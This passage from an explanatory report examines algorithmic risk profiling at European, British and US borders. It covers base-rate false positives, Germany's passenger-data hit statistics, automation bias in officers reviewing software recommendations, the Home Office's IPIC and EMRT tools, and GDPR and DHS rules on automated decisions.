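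But a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair. A profile built from thousands of past decisions averages out differences between officers, so one officer's harshness toward Moroccans may be offset by another's leniency. If almost all of them were somewhat harsh, the bias stays in the average. IOB also adds a recommendation to the officer's judgment without replacing it, so both the profile and the officer's hunches may count against Bikash.

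Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms altogether and to stop using them in the meantime (Van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would end the Dutch risk profiles and the more numerous favourable profiles that speed up applications, but it would not affect officers' unwritten profiles.

### What would settle it

The agencies say that their rules are fairer than officers deciding alone. A ministry could test this by hiding the track from officers for a random sample of applications and comparing refusal rates by nationality. If the gap between similar Nepalese and Indian applicants is wider when officers see the track, the tool adds to the discrimination, while a narrower gap would mean the agencies are right. About 4,000 applications with the track shown and 4,000 with it hidden would be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. The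 Dutch ministry handles nearly half a million applications a year, so it could finish the trial quickly.

Refusal rates alone cannot show whether the extra refusals are deserved. Researchers also need to know who leaves on time, which they can learn from the EES if guards record departures reliably. Suppose 1% of admitted Nepalese visitors overstay, compared with 3% of admitted Indians. Officers may be holding Nepalese applicants to a higher standard, and could admit more of them without more overstays. But these averages can mislead, because one group may include more applicants who are obviously safe. Researchers can make a better comparison using borderline applicants. If applications are assigned to strict and lenient officers at random, these are the extra people the lenient officers admit, and researchers can compare what share of them overstay in each group.

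Testing for racial discrimination also requires data on race, which visa forms do not collect and European data protection law restricts. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax office may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data to check for discrimination. The foreign ministry could ask for the same permission. A separate statistics office could then survey a sample of applicants about their ethnicity and link their answers to their tracks and decisions, without showing the answers to visa officers.

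## How many of the people flagged are flagged wrongly?

The disputes over visa applications were about which people the software flags. But a rule that treated every nationality alike could still flag mostly people who pose no risk. This happens even with very accurate software when the danger is rare enough.

### Rare targets

The share of flags that are right depends partly on the base rate, p, which in the ETIAS example was the 1% of applicants who would overstay. It also depends on two other rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real targets whom the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it flags. Then:

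share of flags that are right = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose 500 million passengers fly in a year and 5,000 of them are terrorists or other serious criminals. The 5,000 is invented, because nobody knows the real number. If a risk-scoring system flags 99% of the criminals and 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 4,950 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones, so about 99% of the people it flags are flagged wrongly.

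Catching the last 50 criminals would hardly change the share of flags that are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower. A higher base rate would also help. If there were 50,000 criminals among the passengers, 9% of the flags would be right.

A flag that is right 1% of the time is still informative, because a random passenger in this example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a criminal and a flagged one has about a 1 in 100 chance. That may justify an officer taking a second look at Anna Novak's booking, which she would never notice, but it would not justify sending her home.

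In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) cite the same figure of 500,000 false positives a year for the EU's PNR system if it is 99.9% accurate. They object that the EU Court of Justice relied on human review to catch such errors without considering how many there would be.

### What happened to Germany's hits

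Germany's Passenger Information Unit compares bookings with police databases and with "patterns", its term for screening rules. Staff check every hit by hand before sending any to officers at the airport. The table combines the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), both government replies to questions from opposition MPs. A case can include several hits on the same passenger and flight, and frequent flyers count once per trip.

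| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from list matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases confirmed and passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Confirmed cases about objects, such as stolen passports | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Wanted people whom officers found | 10,426 | 12,819 |

In 2025 staff confirmed 41% of the cases and dropped about 147,000. They dropped about 1 case for every 1,200 passengers, close to the 0.1% in the invented example. Some of the dropped cases may have been correct matches that the law did not allow staff to pass on.

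A confirmed match also doesn't necessarily mean that officers caught a criminal. Three-quarters of the confirmed cases concerned objects, and the government has no figures on what officers did about them. In the remaining cases, roughly 24,200, officers found 12,819 wanted people. The MPs point out that some passengers never take the flight they booked. Of the people found, 1,556 were wanted for arrest. Police wanted to search others or observe them discreetly, or only needed to know where they were, which can apply to a witness.

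The share of hits in 2025 that were correct depends on what counts as correct. It is 41% if staff only have to confirm the match, about 5% if officers have to find a wanted person, and 0.6% if that person has to be wanted for arrest. The two lower figures could rise if the government tracked the cases about objects.

Nearly all of this concerns list matches, since patterns produced less than 2% of the cases. The government does not say how many of the pattern cases its staff confirmed. The count of wanted people doesn't measure the patterns' accuracy, because it covers only people with a police alert, and patterns are meant to find people without one. Germany therefore publishes no accuracy figure for the hits most similar to those the planned ETIAS screening rules would produce.

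The totals show that patterns flagged about 1 passenger in 38,000, so the FPR was at most 0.0026%, even if every flag was wrong. At that rate, 500 million passengers would produce about 13,000 false flags a year. The figure of 500,000 rests on an assumed error rate and greatly overstates how many false flags patterns as narrow as Germany's would produce. But narrow patterns probably also miss most of the people they are meant to find. If 46 of the 4,615 cases led to a criminal, 1% of the flags were right, as in the example. The police could work out the actual share from their own files.

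The number of active patterns rose from 56 in May 2024 to 83 in October 2025, while the number of cases they produced fell by about a third from one year to the next. One pattern had been running since December 2021. The law requires a review of each pattern at least every six months, so reviewers have repeatedly decided to keep it, but the public can't see the evidence they relied on.

Germany's apparent confirmation rate rose from 18% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 because the government switched from counting hits to counting cases, not because accuracy doubled. The 2023 rate is based on the 383,778 hits and 68,856 confirmed cases given in the Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*.

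Figures for the whole EU are older and come from the European Commission's 2020 review of the PNR law. The review found that software had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and staff had passed on 0.11%. By that count, staff confirmed fewer than one in five flags. According to the Commission's page *Passenger name record (PNR)*, the review showed "tangible results" against terrorism and serious crime. Member states do not have to report their false positive rates, as Wernick and colleagues note, so the Commission cannot compare those results with the errors.

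### How many false alarms would people accept?

Wernick and colleagues asked the Finnish public how many false positives would be too many. In April 2023 a market research company surveyed 1,550 adults, selected to represent the population by age, sex and region. Half answered questions about flights and half about ferries.

Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers. Software had flagged some of them, and police had then looked through those people's personal information. The researchers randomly varied how many of the flagged passengers turned out to be criminals (0 to 4) and how many were false alarms (1 to 30). Respondents then chose whether to prioritize finding criminals, even if more innocent passengers lost their privacy, or protecting innocent passengers, even if the police received fewer alerts.

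Each answer puts a limit on what that person would accept. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose to find criminals would presumably accept more than 10, while someone who chose privacy wanted fewer. From all the answers, the researchers estimated an acceptable level of 25.8 false alarms per 200 air passengers, or 12.9%, and 22.1 per 200 ferry passengers, or 11.1%. Their introduction gives 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, but their results table lists those figures for women asked about flights and men asked about ferries.

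If software wrongly flagged 12.9% of 500 million passengers, it would produce 64.5 million false alarms a year, about 130 times as many as in the example. The researchers calculate that officers in the EU would have to carry out about 140,000 manual checks a day.

The difference between flights and ferries is believable because people were randomly assigned a version. It suggests that Finns who are used to airport security are less willing to see the same methods spread to ships. The percentages are much weaker evidence, because people accepted about as many false alarms when the police had found no criminals as when they had found four. Anyone weighing false alarms against criminals found should have cared about that difference, so many respondents were probably just saying whether they value security more than privacy.

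The scenarios were also very different from real travel. The mildest one had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, five times the rate in the example, and nobody saw more than 30 false alarms. The estimate for women asked about flights, 29.4, is just below that maximum.

In this survey, a false alarm meant that police read someone's data and then correctly cleared them, not that the person was refused a visa. The researchers assumed that the human check never failed. They also mention that Finns trust their police unusually strongly and that people may discount harm they expect to happen to somebody else. Only 2.1% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, so the survey can't show how many false alarms the people most likely to experience them would accept.

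### Outcomes nobody sees

To measure its errors, an agency has to find out whether it was right about both the people it flagged and the people it didn't. When a guard turns a traveller away in Amsterdam, nobody finds out whether that person would have gone home on time, and the same is true of refused ETIAS applicants. Correct and mistaken refusals therefore look the same in the statistics.

Missed targets are hard to count too, because a smuggler who gets through unnoticed leaves no record of the mistake. Wernick and colleagues write that researchers can identify them only in a controlled test, where they already know who the targets are.

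An agency can test at fairly low cost whether its rules predict a common risk such as overstaying, but it usually can't test whether they predict terrorism. If 1% of unflagged visitors overstay, a random sample of 10,000 of them will include about 100 overstayers, and reliable exit records would reveal them. If 1 traveller in 100,000 is a terrorist, officers would have to investigate 100,000 random travellers to expect to meet one, and they might not recognise him.

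Agencies see outcomes mainly for the people they chose to check. As with the two groups of smugglers, officers find more where they look more, so a model trained on their results can learn where they looked.

ICE's Hurricane Score used an earlier ICE decision as a direct input to the next one. From February 2019, ICE applied the score to people living in the community while their immigration cases continued. It rated each person from one to five, with a higher score meaning that the person seemed more likely to disappear. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that one input was how closely ICE had already been monitoring the person.

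Suppose two brothers with identical histories report to different offices. One officer asks for a monthly phone call, and the other, who is more cautious, orders an ankle monitor. Both brothers keep every appointment, but at the next review the one with the monitor gets a higher risk score. His officer sees the score and leaves the monitor on, which then counts against him again.

Past supervision can be a fair clue if the officer had a good reason for it, such as a missed hearing, but then the model could use the missed hearing itself. The mistake would also be hard to see in the results. If the brother with the monitor never disappears, ICE can credit the monitor, and if he does disappear, the score looks right. ICE could have tested the score by relaxing supervision for some high scorers at random and checking whether they still turned up.

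The Department of Homeland Security listed the Hurricane Score as retired in its July 2026 inventory of AI tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The article gives no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended.

### What do the EES refusals prove?

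The Commission points to refusals of entry as evidence that the EES works. It had counted 16,000 refusals by late February 2026 and about 32,000 by 20 April, according to The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026) and VisasNews. By late September the total had reached 70,000, with 210 million crossings registered (Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026)).

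A refusal is a benefit of the EES only if it was correct and the guard would have let the person in without the system. The obvious comparison is with the years before the EES. osna.fm's *EU Border Controls See Surge in Denied Entries and Deportations in 2025* gives Eurostat's figure of 123,835 refusals at the EU's external borders in 2024, the last full year without the system, or about 10,300 a month. Between 20 April and late September 2026, when the EES was officially in full operation, the Commission's total for refusals grew by about 7,100 a month.

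Border guards refused more people before the EES, so the 70,000 refusals don't by themselves show that the system caught 70,000 people whom the old checks would have missed. The lower count doesn't show that the EES made borders laxer either, because the two counts cover slightly different countries and travellers, and guards sometimes switched parts of the system off.

The reasons for refusal point the same way. eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) breaks down 19,985 refusals from January to March:

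| Reason for refusal | Refusals |
|---|---:|
| Purpose and conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 |
| Already stayed three months in a six-month period | 4,353 |
| Entry ban in the Schengen Information System | 2,705 |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 |
| Not enough money for the stay | 1,401 |
| False travel document, visa or permit | 200 |
| All other reasons | 1,467 |

The largest group depended on a guard's judgement of the traveller's plans, which needs no fingerprints. Guards could also look up entry bans before the EES. The breakdown has no category for people whose fingerprints showed that they were travelling under a new name. The Commission could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the number of such people.

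eu-LISA published no figures on overstayers for that quarter, although overstays look like the system's clearest success because it was built to count days. Many entries and exits were missing during the roll-out, so under EU rules authorities had to disregard the automatic calculation of each visitor's stay. Guards must have based at least some of the 4,353 refusals on something else, and they were still stamping passports at the time. The Connexion looked for comparable overstay figures from before the EES and found none.

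Some people in the later counts had not yet overstayed. The Connexion's *EES* (2026) reports a July total of 8,739 people whose travel plans would have taken them over their limit. Stopping them may be correct, but it differs from catching someone who stayed illegally.

Other apparent overstayers had left on time, like Anna in the earlier example. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) reports that unrecorded exits have made the system wrongly show that travellers broke the 90-day rule. The page's title refers to thousands of cases, but EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) traces the story to only dozens of readers who contacted Which?.

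The fault itself is well established, though. The Dutch border police, the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, acknowledge on their help page *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that records can be missing and that one person can have two files. Britain's Foreign Office changed its travel advice on 11 August because of the problem, according to Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits* (2026). The same article gives Spain's fines for less serious immigration offences as €500 to €10,000.

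The base-rate formula shows how much a few missing exits matter. Suppose 1% of visitors overstay and the EES flags all of them. If it also misses the exits of 0.1% of the people who leave on time, 91% of its overstay flags are right. With the same FPR, only 1% of flags were right in the terrorism example, because terrorists are much rarer than overstayers. If the system misses 1% of on-time exits instead, only about half of the flags are right. The guard at the arrivals desk will see a larger share of wrong flags than either figure suggests, because overstayers who are still in Europe don't turn up to be checked, while wrongly flagged people like Anna do.

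Border posts started using the EU's EES at different times between October 2025 and April 2026, so researchers could test its effect by comparing how refusals changed at posts that had just switched it on and at similar posts that had not yet done so. eu-LISA did not publish figures for individual posts during the roll-out, but researchers could ask national authorities for their own records.

Germany's arrests from passenger data come closer to showing a benefit. Someone who flies in from outside the Schengen area has to show a passport anyway, and the guard can find an arrest warrant then. On most flights within the EU, nobody checks passports on arrival, so an arrest is much more likely to depend on the airline's data. The German government attributed 616 of the 1,525 arrests in 2024 to flights within the EU. It gave the same number for 2023, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.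 For 2025, it said it does not keep the figure.

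## Do officers correct the machine or follow it?

Agencies answer most objections to their software by pointing out that an officer makes the decision. The Home Office said this about its visa streaming tool, the Dutch foreign ministry says it about IOB, and staff will examine every ETIAS hit. This is a good answer if officers notice the software's errors and act on them.

Officers clearly do correct the machine sometimes. In 2025, staff at Germany's Passenger Information Unit dropped 59% of the cases their system produced. But nearly all of those cases were matches with a list, which are much easier to disprove than an inferred risk.

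### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine's advice instead of one's own checks. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

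Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann studied a task closer to supervising an e-gate in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). Volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and a label on the screen already gave an answer, which was usually right. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

Students and volunteers have little training and nothing at stake, so these results can't show how often an experienced officer would follow the machine. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers who used such software every day. It compares an applicant's photograph with the passport office's database and returns the most similar faces, and an officer must pick out a match or reject them all. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong,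 and the passport officers did no better. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so training may help where routine experience does not. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, but a better search can also return more convincing lookalikes for the officer to reject.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that Dutch civil servants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. They gave 1,345 civil servants an invented personnel decision, with advice from one or the other. The result doesn't show that the civil servants had good reasons for following either. They may also have been unusually wary of algorithms, because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm.

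The students in these laboratory experiments faced little blame for their mistakes, but border officers can face a lot. If an officer clears a flagged traveller who later commits a crime, superiors and journalists will want to know why, but if the officer refuses an honest traveller, probably nobody will find out. Officers therefore have an added reason to follow the flag.

### Acceptance rates at work

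The Dutch experiment with 42 visa officers found no significant effect of the track labels, but it was too small to rule one out. A larger field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), examined a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

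By contrast, Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks in Polish job centres changed the category a computer had assigned in only 0.58% of cases. The clerks had little time, and some feared how their supervisors would react to a change.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers are approving recommendations without checking them, because the software may usually be right. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer accepts 95% of them. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth file without reading it also accepts 95%, but catches only two or three of the 50 mistakes. An agency has to know how many of the wrong recommendations its officers reject to judge how well they review.

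Agencies can also change what the software recommends. ICE uses the Risk Classification Assessment when it decides whether to detain people during their immigration cases, and in 2017 it removed the software's ability to recommend release. Lawyers in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020) presented figures showing that before June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people rated low-risk, and afterwards it released about 3%. Officers could still release people, and the government was also pushing for tougher enforcement, so the software change may explain only part of the fall. But an officer who agreed with the software was no longer checking anything, because it could never recommend release.

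### How a case reaches a caseworker in Britain

Britain's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends what action to take on people already in the country who may have no right to stay. The Home Office began piloting it in 2016. The campaign group Privacy International and several law firms and charities spent years requesting its manuals and received redacted copies. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes their contents.

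IPIC works through business rules, which are conditions that staff have written in advance. If someone's record meets the conditions, the software recommends a next step. An invented rule might select people who have lost their asylum appeals and hold valid passports, and recommend preparing their removal. The Home Office blacked out the real conditions. The manuals cover several kinds of action:

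- preparing removals from Britain
- following up failed applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay after Brexit
- moving people to digital reporting, instead of visits to a reporting centre
- arranging voluntary departures or emergency travel documents, or detaining people when they report
- tracing people who have absconded
- sharing records with other public bodies, which may then stop benefits or charge for medical treatment

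The software draws on nationality, age, addresses, travel documents, immigration history and criminal records. It also uses data from electronic tags, links to other people, and markers of illness or vulnerability. The redactions often hide whether an illness marker protects someone from an unsuitable measure or helps to select them for one.

A manager then assigns the recommendations to a group of caseworkers. For some rules, the manager can filter cases by age or nationality, and the Home Office's equality assessment describes using filters to find people for charter flights. Two people with identical histories may come up for removal at different times because the department has a charter flight to one of their countries.

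The caseworker sees tabs on the person's identity, documents, family, vulnerability and possible barriers to removal, such as a pending claim. The removals manual also tells caseworkers to check the department's main databases before they accept, reject or pause a recommendation. Accepting and rejecting involve different steps:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None required | Choose one from a menu |
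| Main casework system | Enter the action so that it can go ahead | Update the record so that IPIC does not repeat the recommendation |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls the extra work and the unequal deadlines "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. According to the removals manual, the menu is meant to help find faults in the rules or data. That is a sensible purpose, but the menu can only reveal faults that a caseworker has already noticed. Asking caseworkers for reasons on a random sample of accepted cases would reveal more.

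The deadlines are harder to interpret. A caseworker has four times as long to reverse a decision in the person's favour as to reverse one against them, but the department may want accepted cases to move quickly. Under the manual for sharing records with other agencies, managers must also alert the business rules team if "too many cases have been rejected", though no threshold is visible. But they must check samples of both accepted and rejected cases.

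The manuals show that caseworkers must explain more when they reject a recommendation than when they accept one, but not whether this affects their decisions. To find out, the Home Office could require reasons for acceptance in a randomly chosen half of its work groups, then have experienced staff recheck a sample of decisions from each half. The department could publish acceptance rates much sooner, because IPIC already produces reports on caseworkers' activity over periods of up to six months.

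### A tagging tool that cannot recommend removing the tag

The Home Office built a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), for foreign offenders it tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. Officials must review the tracking every three months. The department first used the tool in November 2022 and carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023.

A caseworker enters the person's reference number, and the form fills in details such as the sentence and a harm score. The score can reach 600 and places the person in one of five tiers, each with a minimum monitoring period. Someone with a six-year sentence would typically spend 12 months with an ankle tag and another 30 with a handheld device, which also tracks them around the clock and requires fingerprint scans several times a day. The published policy describes these periods as indicative and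 does not explain how the software calculates the score.

The caseworker then enters any illness or vulnerability, failures to charge the tag, missed appointments and new convictions. A tag that has been out of contact for more than seven days without a good explanation counts as a breach. The software then returns either green, meaning that the person should move to the handheld device, or red, meaning that the ankle tag should stay.

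Neither result ends the monitoring. The person in the example would have about 14 reviews over 42 months, and the tool could not recommend stopping at any of them. Caseworkers could decide to stop it themselves, since Home Office policy tells them to consider whether someone still needs monitoring, but the disclosed forms have no standard wording for that decision. The software does supply a sentence in the caseworker's voice for a move to the handheld device: "I have decided it is proportionate".

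Privacy International found no sign in the manuals that anyone reviews the harm score itself. Caseworkers check that the minimum period has passed, but the score sets the length of that period. Moving someone to the handheld device early because of a vulnerability requires a request from a senior official.

The Home Office says it stopped using the EMRT in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International doubts this, citing a May 2024 letter to a tagged person's lawyers, according to which officials had entered his details into "a support tool". The letter refers to an earlier review whose date is blacked out, so it does not show whether this happened after August 2023. The January 2025 bail policy still allows for such a tool.

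### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says IPIC "is not trained", does no profiling and only makes recommendations. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes this reply and accepts it. The department also says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance. It argued that publishing the rules in full would help people avoid enforcement. But the ICO was ruling on a freedom of information request, and noted that many of Privacy International's arguments concerned data protection law instead.

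The statement about training is correct, but human-written rules can profile people too. The legal definition of profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, with or without machine learning. In its data protection assessment, as quoted by Privacy International, the Home Office accepts that IPIC involves profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects. It is also true that, under the procedure, IPIC only makes recommendations, but the Home Office has not published the figures that would show whether caseworkers treat them as recommendations.

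Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025, asking it to order the Home Office to stop using both tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint. The ICO had announced no result by early December 2026. Chiusi's October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group, *Automated Discrimination*, still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using.

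### When is an output "a principal basis"?

In the United States, the human's role also determines which safeguards an agency must provide. Under an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, a federal AI tool is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must then test the tool, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, build in a fail-safe and offer a way to appeal. The memo presumes that some uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular tool isn't.

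DHS has used this power often. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), its January inventory listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Without those 46 exemptions, the high-impact list would have been nearly twice as long. Many of the exempted uses were at CBP and ICE, which together accounted for 134 uses of AI, based on figures in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

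One exempted tool is ELITE, which the data company Palantir supplies to ICE. DHS says ELITE only produces standardised addresses, so it is not a principal basis for a decision. Another is a surveillance tower that detects movement near the border, classifies the source and alerts agents if it is probably a person. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

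Froude is right about the tower, because an agent who looks at the picture can see that a cow caused the alert but will not see a person the software ignored. Froude's wider argument, that people can't judge an output independently once they have seen it, goes too far. It would make almost any tool an agent consults, even a telephone directory, a principal basis for the decision. A better test is whether officers would have decided differently without the output, which an agency can measure by withholding it in some cases.

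Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out in an analysis of an earlier inventory that "a principal basis" in the memo need only be an important factor, not the main one. An officer can make the final decision and still rely on software for an important part of it. DHS nevertheless appears to have treated human review as enough to take many tools out of the category.

In July 2026 DHS published an updated inventory. FedScoop found that it had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but had also downgraded several tools:

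| Tool | Change in July 2026 | Explanation from DHS |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact; details of safeguards deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, used to check visa applicants | No longer high-impact | It is an advanced search tool, not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Returned to pilot status; details of safeguards deleted | None |

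The first two tools no longer have to meet minimum requirements such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Small, short pilots are also exempt, though agencies should apply the safeguards where practicable. DHS had previously listed the number plate tool as operational since September 2025. Once an entry is deleted, outsiders can no longer see whether the safeguard exists, though the deletion does not prove that the agency dropped it. By contrast, the update made the TSA's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, high-impact, though DHS said that an appeal process was not applicable to it.

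High-impact status does not guarantee protection either. In January, the face recognition app Mobile Fortify was classified as high-impact, but ICE was already using it without a completed impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. According to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), a new directive has since September let the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its list of prohibited uses. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

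### Decisions based "solely" on automation

European law gives human involvement even more weight. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

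Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an officer click "accept". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so review by an officer who routinely applies a score without any real influence on the outcome does not count.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that there would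 otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

This reasoning makes acceptance rates legally important at borders. Dutch officers refused 33% of applications on the intensive track, so it would be hard to argue that the track determined the outcome. The argument would be much stronger if caseworkers accepted 99% of the recommendations from a tool like IPIC. The EMRT's harm score is even closer to SCHUFA's, because it sets a minimum period that caseworkers apparently do not review. But the court was ruling on a private contract, and a government can authorise automated decisions by law, so a finding that a border tool had made the decision would often lead to stronger safeguards rather than a ban.

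The ruling came after Brexit, so British courts do not have to follow it, and Parliament has since relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer have to meet one of three exceptions to make most automated decisions with significant effects. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. These protections mostly apply after the decision and only help people who know how to use them.

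Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. IPIC uses markers of illness, so the Home Office may benefit less from the change than a bank would. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the quality of the caseworker's review still matters.

The ICO's draft guidance could further narrow the rules on automated decision making. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains that systems that only apply criteria set by a human would not be covered, such as a till that accepts only certain payment cards. The Home Office could argue that IPIC does the same. That would stretch the example a long way, because IPIC has to evaluate a person's history, not just recognise a type of card.

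### What makes review a real check

Reviewers need enough time to disagree. An officer with 60 files to get through in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, including any explanation for a rejection. Staff cuts reduce that time further. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which has the same problem although it does not run borders. Software can free up time, which is the Home Office's stated aim for IPIC, but this improves the review only if managers let caseworkers spend that time on the files.

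Officers also need information that the software did not use. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania had such information, while an EMRT caseworker mostly reconsiders facts already in the form. Having officers record their own view before they see the recommendation would help, since the face-matching volunteers did worse when a wrong answer was already on the screen. This takes longer, so an agency might reserve it for cases that could end in refusal or detention.

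An officer must have the authority to choose any lawful outcome, including release or the end of monitoring, and disagreeing with the machine should take no more effort or seniority than agreeing with it. Managers can undermine this by blaming staff for a high rejection rate when the rules may be the problem.

Finally, a correction has to reach the database. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border watchlist platform, where a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time, with a system called Helios. Only the owner of the original data could change a record in Helios, and the department had not set up a way for border staff to report errors. It also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it nearly impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

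The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Officers wrongly held people for extra checks because of inaccurate records. A temporary reporting system started only in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Before the system started, an officer could recognise a mistake and let the traveller through, but the record could remain and cause her to be stopped again on her next trip.

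Officers also need to learn when they were wrong, but they rarely find out after refusing someone. At airports, X-ray software gives screeners this feedback by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag and then showing them whether they spotted it. A visa office could similarly add a few invented files with recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many of those recommendations its officers reject.

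## What does the law require, and can a traveller contest a score?

An officer who notices a wrong score can correct it if the database allows it, but a traveller has to seek a correction from outside the agency, often from another country and without knowing what the software found. Her chances of success depend on what the government must tell her and whether a judge may examine the rule that flagged her.

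### The EU judgment on passenger data

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's 2016 law on passenger name records (PNR). The law implemented an EU directive and extended it to other transport, such as trains and buses. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the directive was valid. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it much more narrowly than governments had.

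Governments may still collect PNR on every flight into or out of the EU and compare it with databases and risk criteria. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that the CJEU recognised this as "continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance". The court accepted it only where strictly necessary, and only against terrorism and serious crime.

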